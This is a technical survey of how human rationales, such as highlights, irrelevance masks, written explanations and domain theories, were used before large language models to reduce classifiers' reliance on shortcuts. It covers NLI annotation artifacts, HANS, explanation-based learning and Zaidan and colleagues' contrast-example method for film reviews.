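# Human rationales and reliance on shortcuts in machine learning before large language models

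## What rationales are and how reliance on shortcuts is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as e-mails into spam and not spam. In supervised classification, people collect examples and label each one with the correct category. A learning algorithm then adjusts the classifier, or model, until its outputs match the labels. A feature is anything the model can read from an input, such as a word, a pixel or a patient's age. A label doesn't include the reason it is correct. The reason a person gives for a label is called a rationale. From the 1980s on, researchers tried to supply rationales along with labels by having people highlight evidence, mark features as irrelevant, write short explanations or set down a theory of the domain. Much of this work rested on the hope that a model trained with rationales would depend less on features that happen to predict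 the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

### Several rules can fit the same data

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A model could therefore tell them apart by at least three rules, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or location. The network used location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

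Location in this example is a shortcut, also called a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations where people want to use the model. Researchers normally test a model by measuring its accuracy on a random part of the data that they set aside before training. This will not reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut works as well on that part as on the training data. A shifted test, such as the pictures with moved shapes, breaks or reverses the link between shortcut and label.

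If two features agree on every training example, they are confounded, and the labels alone can't show which one matters. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticizes an earlier definition of spurious correlation for leaving out this case. A rationale can help most here, because collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two features.

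The best-known example comes from a large project in the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that a less accurate system, which produced readable rules, learned from one of the datasets that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. But a model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have favored sending asthma patients home, without the care that had lowered their risk. The project chose logistic regression over neural networks because it is a simpler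 model whose weights a person can read and correct. The team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, but they worried that it might have learned other patterns of this kind that they had no way to see.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer readable model to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, 46 features and a death rate of 10.86%. The asthma pattern appeared again. The 4,352 patients in the test set had received the same kind of care as the 9,847 in the training set, so the pattern would, if anything, have improved test accuracy. Because the model kept a separate curve for each feature, an expert could delete the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Deleting the curve wrongly treats asthma as irrelevant, while redrawing it adds what doctors know.

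### Highlights, masks and written explanations

Rationales differ in the same way in how much they can express. Many of the studies use natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, give a pair that runs roughly like this:

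- Premise: on a track, a white dog is running a race with the number eight on its coat.
- Hypothesis: the white racing dog is running around in its owner's yard.
- Label: contradiction.

A highlight marks the words that support the label, which here could be "track" and "yard". An irrelevance mask marks what the model should not use, such as the dog's color and number. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) stores these masks as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each example and a column for each feature, so a feature can be off limits in one example and allowed in another. A written explanation is free text. The one for this pair, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", comes from *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), a large collection of such explanations.

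The written explanation contains a fact about the world that appears in neither sentence of the pair. A highlight can mark "track" and "yard" but cannot state that a dog on one is not in the other. In the pneumonia case, a mask could mark asthma as a feature to ignore, but only a written explanation could add that asthma is dangerous and that intensive care hides the danger. However, highlights and masks correspond to features one by one, so a training procedure can use them directly, whereas someone has to work out how a written explanation should affect the model.

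Words outside a highlight can still be evidence for the label, so it can be a mistake to use the highlight as a mask that treats them as irrelevant. Typical instructions ask annotators for enough evidence to support the label, not all of it. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a review that calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and then refuses to waste more words on it. The first phrase is enough to settle the label, so an annotator may stop there, but the second is also evidence. An unmarked word may therefore be a shortcut, harmless filler or a valid reason for the label.

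### Known shortcuts in natural language inference

NLI became a popular test case because researchers know its shortcuts unusually well. The Stanford dataset SNLI holds about 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers saw a premise, usually an image caption, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Although the correct label depends on the premise, the classifier got 67.0% of the test labels right, against 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI (MNLI), a later dataset with more varied text, it scored about 53%, against 35% for the same baseline.

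The workers' habits explain the result. To contradict a caption, they often wrote "nobody" or "no", or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts any activity. Many captions described dogs, so "cat" came to signal contradiction. For entailment they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors", and for neutral they added a purpose or a detail. The instructions may be partly responsible, because their example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors". *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also succeed on pairs written by large language models.

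Gururangan and colleagues tested whether models that see both sentences use these giveaways. They split the SNLI test set into examples the hypothesis-only classifier got right (easy) and examples it got wrong (hard). One strong model of the time scored 92.4% on the easy examples and 69.4% on the hard ones, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on the giveaways. The hard examples may be harder for other reasons as well, though. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples with a giveaway and edited the context until a different label was correct. The models they tested changed their predictions to match. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found mixed results, with some models still relying on part of the input.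 A hypothesis-only classifier can therefore show that the data contain a shortcut, but not that a given model uses it.

The evidence about models is much more direct for a different shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models assume a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the judge and the actor are swapped in the premise. The MNLI training set contains 2,158 examples that support the rule and only 261 that contradict it. To test whether models had learned it, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a shifted test of 30,000 sentence pairs. The rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for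 the other half.

BERT, then a leading language model, scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test after training on MNLI. On HANS, it was right in at least 95% of the cases where the rules work. Where they fail, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% on the three versions, when guessing would have given 50%. Difficulty alone does not explain these low scores, since crowd workers averaged 76%, with errors spread evenly over both halves, and three linguists averaged 97%. BERT could also learn the distinction. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the same templates to the training data, it got essentially everything right. When they left some templates out, it did well on some of those and scored 0% on others. A good HANS score therefore means little if the training data already contained HANS-like sentences.

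HANS is still in use. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), LLaMA and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI correctly classified only 39.2% and 45.1% of the non-entailment cases in HANS.

Scores like these also vary a great deal by chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. Ordinary accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object ("The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor"), accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. It was not possible to tell from ordinary accuracy which runs had learned to attend to word order. A study that trains one model with rationales and one without could easily find a large difference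 on a shifted test that is due to chance and not to the rationales.

### Attribution, plausibility and faithfulness

Instead of testing behavior, attribution methods try to identify what the model used. An attribution gives each part of an input a score that estimates how much that part influenced the output. A common example is the input gradient, which is the derivative of the output with respect to each feature. It measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed.

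Ross and colleagues tested input gradients on pictures of handwritten digits. They put a small gray square in a corner of each picture, with a shade that encoded the digit in training but was random in the test. Their network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test. The input gradients were large on the gray square, which showed that the network was relying on it. However, input gradients describe only the effect of small changes to one particular input, and when the model is very sure of its answer, they can be close to zero even for features that matter.

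Plausibility and faithfulness are two standards for judging an explanation, and they are easy to confuse. Plausibility is how well a model's explanation agrees with a human rationale, or more loosely how convincing people find it. Faithfulness, also called fidelity, is how well the explanation reflects what the model actually used. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes an imaginary system that marks random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the more convincing explanations accompany correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment should not be used to measure faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation.

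If a model decides by the word "nobody", a faithful attribution marks "nobody", and a human annotator will disagree with it. Training with rationales can push the attribution toward the annotator's highlight, which makes it more plausible by construction, but the model may still be using "nobody". One way to check is to erase words and see how the prediction changes. Sufficiency measures whether the rationale alone supports the prediction, and comprehensiveness measures whether removing the rationale undermines the prediction.

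### Accuracy, labels and shortcuts are separate claims

Work on rationales often conflates three claims, any of which can be true while the others are false: that rationales raise ordinary accuracy, that they reduce the number of labels needed, and that they reduce reliance on shortcuts.

Ordinary accuracy is the easiest to check, by training on the same examples with and without rationales, several times each, and comparing the results on held-out data from the same source. Measuring savings in labels requires repeating the comparison with different amounts of data, to find how many plain labels it takes to match a smaller set with rationales. A fair count also includes the annotators' time, because marking evidence takes longer than choosing a label. An ordinary test set is enough to measure both accuracy and label savings.

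Accuracy on the ordinary test is not an adequate measure of reliance on shortcuts. It can even fall when a model relies on them less, because the shortcuts worked on that test. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a training method that uses no human rationales. It raised BERT's score on HANS by 12.58 points and lowered its score on MNLI by up to 1.2 points. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that in models trained to write explanations, changes in ordinary accuracy did not fully account for changes in reliance on shortcuts.

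A shifted test, such as HANS, or a direct probe of feature use can settle the third claim. Ross, Peters and Marasović measured the gap in accuracy between "easy" test examples, where known shortcuts point to the right label, and "hard" ones, where they point to a wrong label. A smaller gap suggests less reliance on those shortcuts. Their easy set for NLI had only 76 examples, so one answer changes the accuracy on it by more than a percentage point. Any shifted test also covers only the shortcuts its makers thought of.

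A direct test of whether a model relies on a feature is to change that feature while keeping the correct answer the same. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model rewrite sentence pairs to remove a suspicious pattern without changing the correct label, then measured how much the classifier's prediction moved. Of ten patterns that predicted labels in MNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a similar model with better pretraining, used six. Neither used a pattern that paired "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it was strongly tied to one label in the data. In a check of 100 rewrites, six had changed the correct label. Removing one pattern also often disturbs others, so the measured shift is best read as an upper limit on what any single pattern contributes.

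## Explanation-based learning from a theory of the domain, 1986–1996

In the 1980s several researchers built programs that used a theory of the subject to form a general rule from a single labeled example, an approach called explanation-based learning. Such a program first proves from the theory that the label is correct, then builds a rule from only the features that appear in the proof. People supply their reasons once, as a theory for the whole domain, and the program works out the reason for each label. DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, trace the idea to a 1972 robot planner and credit its revival to Silver, Mitchell and DeJong, who worked independently.

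### How a proof becomes a rule

Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, set out a single algorithm, EBG, meant to cover the earlier programs. It takes four inputs: a definition of the concept, one example of it, a domain theory made up of facts and if-then rules, and a criterion for which terms the finished rule may use. Without the criterion there would be nothing to learn, because the definition is already correct. But a program can't easily check the definition against the features it observes.

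In one of their examples, the concept is a pair of objects where it is safe to stack the first on the second. By definition a pair is safe if the lower object isn't fragile or if the upper one is lighter. The training example is a red box on a blue end table. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, and the description also lists the owners, Bonnie and Clyde. The theory includes these rules:

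- An object's weight is its volume times its density.
- An end table weighs 5, by default.
- An object that weighs less than another is lighter than it.

EBG then takes two steps.

1. **Explain.** The program proves that the example fits the definition. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, the table weighs 5, and 0.1 is less than 5, so the box is lighter and the pair is safe.
2. **Generalize.** The program works backward from the conclusion through the same rules, with variables *x* and *y* in place of the box and the table, and collects the conditions under which each rule applies. "Safe to stack *x* on *y*" becomes "*x* is lighter than *y*", then "the weight of *x* is less than the weight of *y*". The weight of *x* becomes its volume times its density. The weight of *y* becomes 5, on the condition that *y* is an end table.

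The resulting rule is that it is safe to stack *x* on *y* if *y* is an end table and the volume of *x* times its density is less than 5. Variables replace the box's own volume and density, but the 5 stays because it came from the theory. Some earlier programs relied on the assumption that replacing a proof's constants with variables would always generalize it. Mitchell and colleagues use this example to show why the backward pass is necessary.

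Their other well-known example needs only the simpler replacement. A cup is defined as an object that is liftable, stable and an open vessel. According to the theory, a light object with a handle is liftable, a flat bottom makes an object stable, and an upward-pointing concavity makes it an open vessel. From one cup that belongs to Edgar, the program learns that anything light with a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing concavity is a cup, regardless of who owns it.

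### Why color and owner cannot enter the rule

If the upper object were red in every safe stack given to a program, a method that looks for what the examples have in common might well learn the rule "red on top". EBG does not count how often a feature occurs with the label, so more red examples would not change its rule. A feature enters the rule only if the proof uses it, and nothing in the theory connects color or ownership with weight. Even if color and weight were perfectly confounded, EBG would still base its rule on weight.

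The same property helps with features that are relevant but complicated. Mitchell and colleagues note that similarity-based methods usually try simple features first. Such a method would have to test a vast number of irrelevant features, such as whether the owners are of different sexes, before it considered whether volume times density is less than 5. EBG takes this condition directly from the proof.

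In the terms used for later work, the features in the proof are a highlight and everything else falls under an irrelevance mask. Like many human highlights, this one can leave out valid evidence. The pair is also safe if the end table is sturdy, but the learned rule omits sturdiness and covers only end tables. As long as the theory is correct, the rule can miss safe pairs but will never accept an unsafe one.

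EBG's protection against shortcuts comes entirely from its domain theory. If that theory had included a rule that red things are light, EBG could have learned from a single example to rely on color.

### Proofs that keep too much

DeJong and Mooney objected that EBG's rules were too narrow to be useful. Their program read a short story in which John points a gun at Mary, drives her to his hotel and locks her in his room. He then telephones her father Fred, a millionaire, and trades her for $250,000. The story also mentions Mary's blue jeans. When the program removed every detail that did not help explain how John got the money, it dropped only the jeans. The explanation uses the gun, the telephone and the fact that Fred is Mary's father, so EBG's rule for kidnapping would require all three, including the telephone.

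Their alternative gives the program a library of schemata, which are general descriptions of familiar actions such as capturing someone or striking a bargain. After building the explanation and dropping what doesn't support the goal, the program replaces each part that is a routine instance of a schema with the schema itself, so "capture" replaces the details about the gun and the car. The program then replaces specific facts with more abstract ones where the explanation still holds, so telephoning becomes communicating and a father becomes someone with a close relationship to the victim. If the program was watching an expert, it also swaps clumsy steps for more efficient ones it already has.

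The problem persisted after this proposal. Etzioni and Minton write in *Why EBL Produces Overly-Specific Knowledge* that, in practice, the method often retained extraneous features of its training examples. These features enter a rule differently from shortcuts. The telephone is included because one particular proof uses it, and it would be included even if no other kidnapper had ever used one. These features also do less harm than shortcuts, because the rule is valid where it applies, though it applies too rarely.

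### Wrong and incomplete theories

A wrong theory is a more serious problem. DeJong and Mooney's example is a cup with a suitcase handle, like a small pail. The theory behind the cup rule justified handles by comparison with suitcases, so this cup counts as liftable, but a hand on the handle gets in the way of drinking. Adding "possible to drink from" to the definition would not be enough, because the conditions interfere with each other and the theory treats them separately. DeJong and Mooney suggested letting the program fail on such a case, trace the failure back through its proof and narrow the step responsible, but they knew of no program at the time that did this.

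Mitchell and colleagues conceded that for most real tasks it is unrealistic to assume a theory strong enough to prove the labels. Some theories are incomplete, as in economics, where nobody can prove that a given stock had to double in a year. Others are complete but unusable, like the rules of chess, which determine whether any opening move is good through a proof no one could carry out. A theory can also be inconsistent. The stacking theory gives an end table a weight of 5, but also a weight equal to its volume times its density when both are known, and the two may differ.

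They replied mostly by proposing further research. For chess, a learner could use rough approximations, such as that a king surrounded by friendly pieces is safe. For stocks, even a weak theory suggests that a company's cash on hand may matter and that its president's middle initial probably does not. The stock example drops the requirement of proof and keeps only a judgment about relevance, which is what later researchers asked annotators for.

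Researchers also discussed ways to combine theories with ordinary learning from data. Lebowitz's program UNIMEM searched the voting records of members of Congress for patterns, such as Midwesterners voting for farm subsidies, and then tried to explain each pattern from a theory. This check would not reliably filter out shortcuts. A theory that included how hospitals treat asthma patients would explain the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, so the check would not remove it.

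Work on explanation-based learning led Mooney's later group to theory refinement, in which a program uses examples to correct a flawed theory, according to the *Publications* page of the University of Texas at Austin Artificial Intelligence Lab.

### Whether the program learns anything new

Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, raised the more basic objection that a rule a program proves from its own theory adds nothing to its knowledge. He built on Allen Newell's proposal to describe a computer system by its goals and knowledge, ignoring how it computes. On this description, a system that knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. Dietterich's example was LEX2, a program that worked out when to apply each step of symbolic integration. Given enough time and memory, it could solve any solvable integral before it learned anything, and learning only made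 it faster. He called this symbol-level learning.

Mitchell and colleagues had already accepted the point but thought it somewhat misleading, because learning to play chess well from the rules is a real achievement even though the rules determine the best strategy. Dietterich found it very unsatisfying to say that a grand master knows no more than a novice who has read the rules. He therefore divided the grand master into a part that knows the rules and a growing store of familiar positions, and said that the second part gains knowledge. Flann and Dietterich later described a way to use EBG's core computation to acquire new knowledge as well.

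Dietterich's analysis also helps to explain why EBG is immune to shortcuts. He contrasted it with AQ11, a program that learns from examples without a theory. Suppose AQ11 sees a small red square and a big black circle, both labeled pretty, and a small black circle labened not pretty. "Big or red" fits these examples, and so does "big or square". Color and shape are confounded, and AQ11 picks one of the two rules without knowing which feature matters. Dietterich called such a step an unjustified inductive leap. These leaps can introduce shortcuts, but a learner also needs them to find out anything from data beyond what it was told. EBG avoids shortcuts by giving up that ability.

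### The cost of learned rules

Learned rules speed up a system only if they save more time than it takes to check whether they apply. Steven Minton found that they often didn't, and named this the utility problem. Holder (1990) describes how one of Minton's early systems got worse for this reason as it accumulated rules.

His answer was PRODIGY, a problem solver that estimates how much search each rule saves, how often it applies and how long it takes to test. Zito-Wolf (1991) gives the main results in *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, a review of Minton's 1988 book of the same title. PRODIGY discarded rules that took more time to test than they saved, and typically kept only about 20% of those it generated. With the remaining rules it ran two to three times as fast in three domains: block stacking, a robot moving between rooms, and job-shop scheduling. This was close to the speedup from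 hand-written rules. Most of the useful rules came from explaining why a choice had failed or had interfered with another goal, and relatively few came from explaining successes.

Other researchers disputed how general these results were. In *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, Etzioni (1990) argued that PRODIGY succeeded where it could find nonrecursive explanations, which don't refer back to the same kind of goal. He also built STATIC, which transforms the problem solver's definitions in advance, without training examples. It matched PRODIGY's learning in all of Minton's problem spaces. This fits Dietterich's view, since everything PRODIGY had learned there was already available in the theory.

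Segre, Elkan and Russell (1991), in *A Critical Look at Experimental Evaluations of EBL*, suspected that some experiments had exaggerated the utility problem. They made up results for five problems to show how much the comparison depends on the time limit. With a limit of one second per problem, the system that learns takes 19% more total time than the one that doesn't. With three seconds, it takes almost 20% less, and without an effective limit almost 52% less. The reversal comes mainly from one hard problem, which takes six seconds without learning and about one with it. Under a short limit, the system that doesn't learn fails on this problem, and its total includes only the time until it gives up.

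According to Segre and colleagues, experiments on explanation-based learning measured whether a system solved more problems or solved them faster. These experiments did not test whether the system relied on shortcuts. Explanation-based generalization (EBG) ignores an irrelevant correlation because of how the algorithm works, provided its theory of the domain is correct, and the experiments on speed are not further evidence of this.

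### Fitting slopes as well as labels

In the early 1990s, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun developed explanation-based neural networks. The method uses neural networks trained earlier on related tasks as its theory, so it does not need a hand-written theory that can prove each label. When a robot is learning which actions to choose, for example, these networks predict what each action will do.

A neural network doesn't produce a proof with some features in it and others left out. Instead, the theory's input gradients, the slopes of its output with respect to each feature, take over the role of the proof. If the theory networks recognize cups correctly, the slope for the flatness of the bottom should be steep and the slope for color close to zero. Mitchell and Thrun trained a new network to match the slopes along with the labels, by minimizing

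$$E = \sum_i \left[ \left(y_i - f(x_i)\right)^2 + \mu_i \sum_j \left( \frac{\partial A(x_i)}{\partial x_i^j} - \frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial x_i^j} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here $x_i$ is a training example, $x_i^j$ is its $j$th feature, $y_i$ is its label, $f$ is the new network and $A$ is the prediction of the theory networks. The first term is the ordinary error on the label. The second is the mismatch between the slopes of the new network and those of the theory networks.

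The weight $\mu_i$ deals with imperfect theories. It is

$$\mu_i = 1 - \frac{|A(x_i) - y_i|}{c}$$

where the constant $c$ keeps it between 0 and 1. If the theory predicts the label of an example exactly, its slopes there get full weight. If it is as wrong as it can be, they get none, and training on that example uses the label alone. A poor theory should then do limited damage, whereas in EBG a single false rule can go directly into what the program learns.

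When features are confounded, the slopes provide information that the labels don't. If all the cups in the training data are red, a network can fit the labels by using either color or shape. But a network that uses color will have a steep slope for color where the theory's slope is flat, and the second term penalizes this mismatch.

However, the theory networks also learned from data and may contain shortcuts. The weighting does not detect them, because a theory that relies on a shortcut predicts the training labels well as long as the shortcut holds in the training data. Its slopes then get a high weight, and the new network learns to use the same feature. Detecting the shortcut requires examples on which it fails, or a person who knows that the feature is irrelevant.

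Mitchell and Thrun tested the method on a simulated robot and were mainly interested in learning from fewer examples, which reduces the number of labels needed. Thrun published a book on the method in 1996. In 2017, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez revived constraints on derivatives by letting people mark the features whose derivatives should be near zero.

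## Highlighted evidence and contrast examples for text classifiers, 2007–2016

Asking people for their reasons one example at a time takes much less preparation than writing a domain theory, which has to cover a whole subject before a program can use it to explain a single label. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had annotators highlight the phrases that made a film review positive or negative. Their learning method used the highlights along with the labels, with the aim of needing fewer labeled reviews. A review contains hundreds of words but has only one label, so a learner normally needs many reviews to identify which words account for the label.

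Other researchers had already asked people to pick out useful features directly, for example by choosing words that indicate a category. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) explain that they preferred highlights partly because an annotator only has to understand the review to mark it. Choosing features is harder, because a word's usefulness depends on which other words the classifier can use, and people can't judge features they can't read, such as a filter in a vision system. The choices are also of little use to anyone who later builds a classifier with different features.

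### Marking the reviews

The 2,000 reviews, half positive and half negative, came from the Internet Movie Database. Earlier researchers had labeled them using the reviewers' own numerical ratings, keeping only reviews with clearly high or low ratings. Even so, most of the reviews mix praise with criticism and plot summary.

The guidelines asked annotators to highlight words and phrases that recommended for or against seeing the film. They had to mark enough to be convincing, but not every such phrase, and could skim the plot summaries. One of the three authors, who knew the labels, marked 1,800 reviews this way, with an average of 8.55 highlights per review. The other 200 reviews were the test set.

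To measure agreement, two authors and two paid students marked a smaller sample, averaging from 5.02 to 11.36 highlights per review. The highlights of the annotator who marked the most overlapped 80.1% of those by the annotator who marked the fewest, whose highlights overlapped only 39.7% of the other's. At least three quarters of each annotator's highlights overlapped someone else's. Annotators marked a few phrases as evidence for opposite labels. For example, one highlighted a remark that a film comes together despite "its numerous flaws" as a reason to call the review positive, and another highlighted part of the same remark as a reason to call the review negative.

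### The contrast constraint

Zaidan and colleagues used a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier at the time. It gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. A total above zero means positive and a total below zero means negative. In symbols, $x_i$ is the list of words in review $i$, stored as a vector with one entry for each of 17,744 words and punctuation marks, $y_i$ is its label (+1 or −1), and $w$ is the vector of weights. Training minimizes

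$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i) \ge 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

The first term keeps the weights small. The constraint requires every review's score to be on the correct side of zero by a margin of at least 1. When a score misses this margin, the slack $\xi_i$ measures the shortfall, and $C$ determines how heavily it is penalized.

For each highlight, Zaidan and colleagues made a copy of the review with that highlight deleted. They called the copy a contrast example. A positive review without one of its best phrases may still be positive, but the classifier should be less sure of it. If $v_{ij}$ is review $i$ without its $j$th highlight, the new constraint is

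$$y_i\,(w\cdot x_i - w\cdot v_{ij}) \ge \mu\,(1-\xi_{ij}),\quad \xi_{ij} \ge 0$$

so the original must score higher than the copy by at least $\mu$, again with some slack. The quantity to minimize gains a term for that slack:

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i + C_{\text{contrast}}\sum_{i,j}\xi_{ij}$$

This looks like a new kind of optimization problem, but it isn't. Dividing the contrast constraint by $\mu$ gives

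$$y_i\,(w\cdot x_{ij}) \ge 1-\xi_{ij}, \quad \text{where} \quad x_{ij} = \frac{x_i - v_{ij}}{\mu}$$

which has the same form as the constraint on an ordinary review. An unmodified SVM program can therefore do the training if the difference vectors $x_{ij}$ join the training set with the label of their review and the price $C_{\text{contrast}}$. The one adjustment concerns the constant that an SVM normally adds to every score. It cancels in the subtraction, so the difference vectors have to leave it out.

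The difference vector is zero for every word outside the highlight, so it is in effect a short review containing only highlighted words. The contrast constraint raises the weights of those words but does not involve any others, so it can reduce a shortcut's weight only indirectly.

Suppose "enchanting" and "animated" are confounded because both occur in every positive review and in no negative one, and annotators highlight only "enchanting". If we ignore all other words and the slack, the two weights in an ordinary SVM must add up to at least 1. Training minimizes the sum of their squares, so both weights are 0.5. The contrast constraint requires the weight of "enchanting" alone to be at least $\mu$. If $\mu$ is 0.5 or less, the weights don't change. If $\mu$ is 0.6, they become 0.6 for "enchanting" and 0.4 for "animated", and if $\mu$ is 1, "animated" gets no weight.

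The method can thus remove a shortcut only if $\mu$ is large enough. Zaidan and colleagues chose $\mu$, $C$ and $C_{\text{contrast}}$ to maximize accuracy on held-out reviews from the same collection, where "animated" predicts the label as well as "enchanting" does.

A highlight can also contain a shortcut. In one sample highlight from the guidelines, a reviewer complains that a film "makes watching Eddie Murphy a tedious experience". Deleting the highlight removes "tedious", but also "Eddie" and "Murphy" unless the names occur elsewhere in the review. The constraint would then push the classifier toward treating the actor's name as evidence of a negative review, too.

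### Accuracy with and without highlights

With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, eliminating about a third of the errors. Each figure is an average over nine classifiers, trained on overlapping sets of reviews and tested on the same 200 reviews. The difference was statistically significant, though it amounted to about seven test reviews per classifier.

Much of the gain came from relatively few highlights. With 800 training reviews, accuracy was 86.9% without highlights, 89.2% when half of the reviews had them and 89.3% when all did. Once 800 reviews had highlights, adding them to more of the training set made no significant difference. Zaidan and colleagues also simulated a lazy annotator by keeping only a random subset of each review's highlights. This worked about as well as keeping all the highlights in a subset of the reviews.

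They then trained ordinary SVMs on parts of the reviews and tested them on complete ones. SVMs trained on the text without its highlights were significantly less accurate than those trained on the full text, and SVMs trained on the highlights alone were even less accurate. Treating each highlight as a separate training example helped somewhat, but accuracy remained well below that of training on the full text.

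So the unhighlighted text contained a lot of information about the label, but these runs can't show how much of it was valid evidence and how much was shortcuts, such as the names of actors.

### What highlighting costs

Zaidan and colleagues timed their four annotators on 150 reviews. For three of them, labeling and highlighting together took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long as labeling alone. The fourth, a fast labeler, took 4.5 times as long. Doing both at once was quicker than doing them separately, because labeling a review already requires reading it and noticing some of the evidence.

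In the table, one unit is the time needed for one plain label, and the factor of two is the one Zaidan and colleagues give for most annotators.

| Training reviews | With highlights | Annotation time | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 | none | 800 | 86.9% |
| 800 | half | 1,200 | 89.2% |
| 800 | all | 1,600 | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | none | 1,600 | 88.5% |
| 1,600 | half | 2,400 | 91.7% |
| 1,600 | all | 3,200 | 92.2% |

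With the same 1,600 units of annotation time, 800 highlighted reviews gave 89.3% accuracy and 1,600 plain ones gave 88.5%. Highlighting only half of the 800 did almost as well and took a quarter less time. The 0.8-point difference amounts to fewer than two reviews out of 200. Zaidan and colleagues reported that adding highlights often brought a significant benefit, and a larger one than adding reviews, but noted that they had not established that it was significantly larger. At the fourth annotator's pace, 800 highlighted reviews would have taken as long as 3,600 plain ones.

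The ratio also depends on the task. Zaidan and colleagues considered theirs close to a worst case, because annotators marked many phrases to support a single yes-or-no label. Later evidence on time is more favorable. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers judge how relevant web pages were to a search topic and give a rationale for each rating. Over 10,000 judgments, workers with some experience of the task needed almost no extra time for the rationales, and their judgments became more reliable.

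### A model of the annotator

The contrast method works only for SVMs and needs some way to delete the evidence. It also treats each highlight as a block, though people tend to mark whole phrases, including words that don't matter. Zaidan and Eisner replaced it with a statistical model of how an annotator decides what to highlight.

In this model, whether an annotator highlights a word in a review depends on the word's weight in the classifier and on the annotator's style. The more strongly a word supports the label, the more likely the annotator is to mark it. Style includes habits such as preferring long highlights or stopping at a period. It can explain why "the" appears in a highlighted phrase, so the classifier doesn't have to give "the" any weight.

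Training then looks for the classifier weights $\theta$ and the style parameters $\phi$ that best explain the labels $y_i$ and the highlights $r_i$ together. Apart from terms that keep the parameters small, it maximizes

$$\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \log p_\phi(r_i \mid x_i, y_i, \theta)$$

The first sum is the ordinary objective for training on labels. The second also contains $\theta$, so the classifier's weights have to make the annotator's highlights probable too. The style parameters are needed only during training.

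The annotator model can predict a highlight on "great" only by raising that word's weight in the classifier. If it could learn directly that people like to highlight "great", it would predict the highlights very well without improving the classifier. The factor $\lambda$, typically between 1/300 and 1/50, is necessary because 100 reviews contain about 74,000 words to mark as inside or outside a highlight but only 100 labels. Without it, training improved the prediction of highlights but worsened the prediction of labels, and accuracy dropped noticeably.

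Unlike the contrast method, this model also learns from the words annotators leave unmarked. If "animated" has a large weight but annotators repeatedly leave it unmarked, the model assigns their highlights a low probability, and training reduces the weight. This directly discourages reliance on a shortcut, but a small $\lambda$ weakens the effect, and Zaidan and Eisner again chose $\lambda$ for accuracy on data from the same collection.

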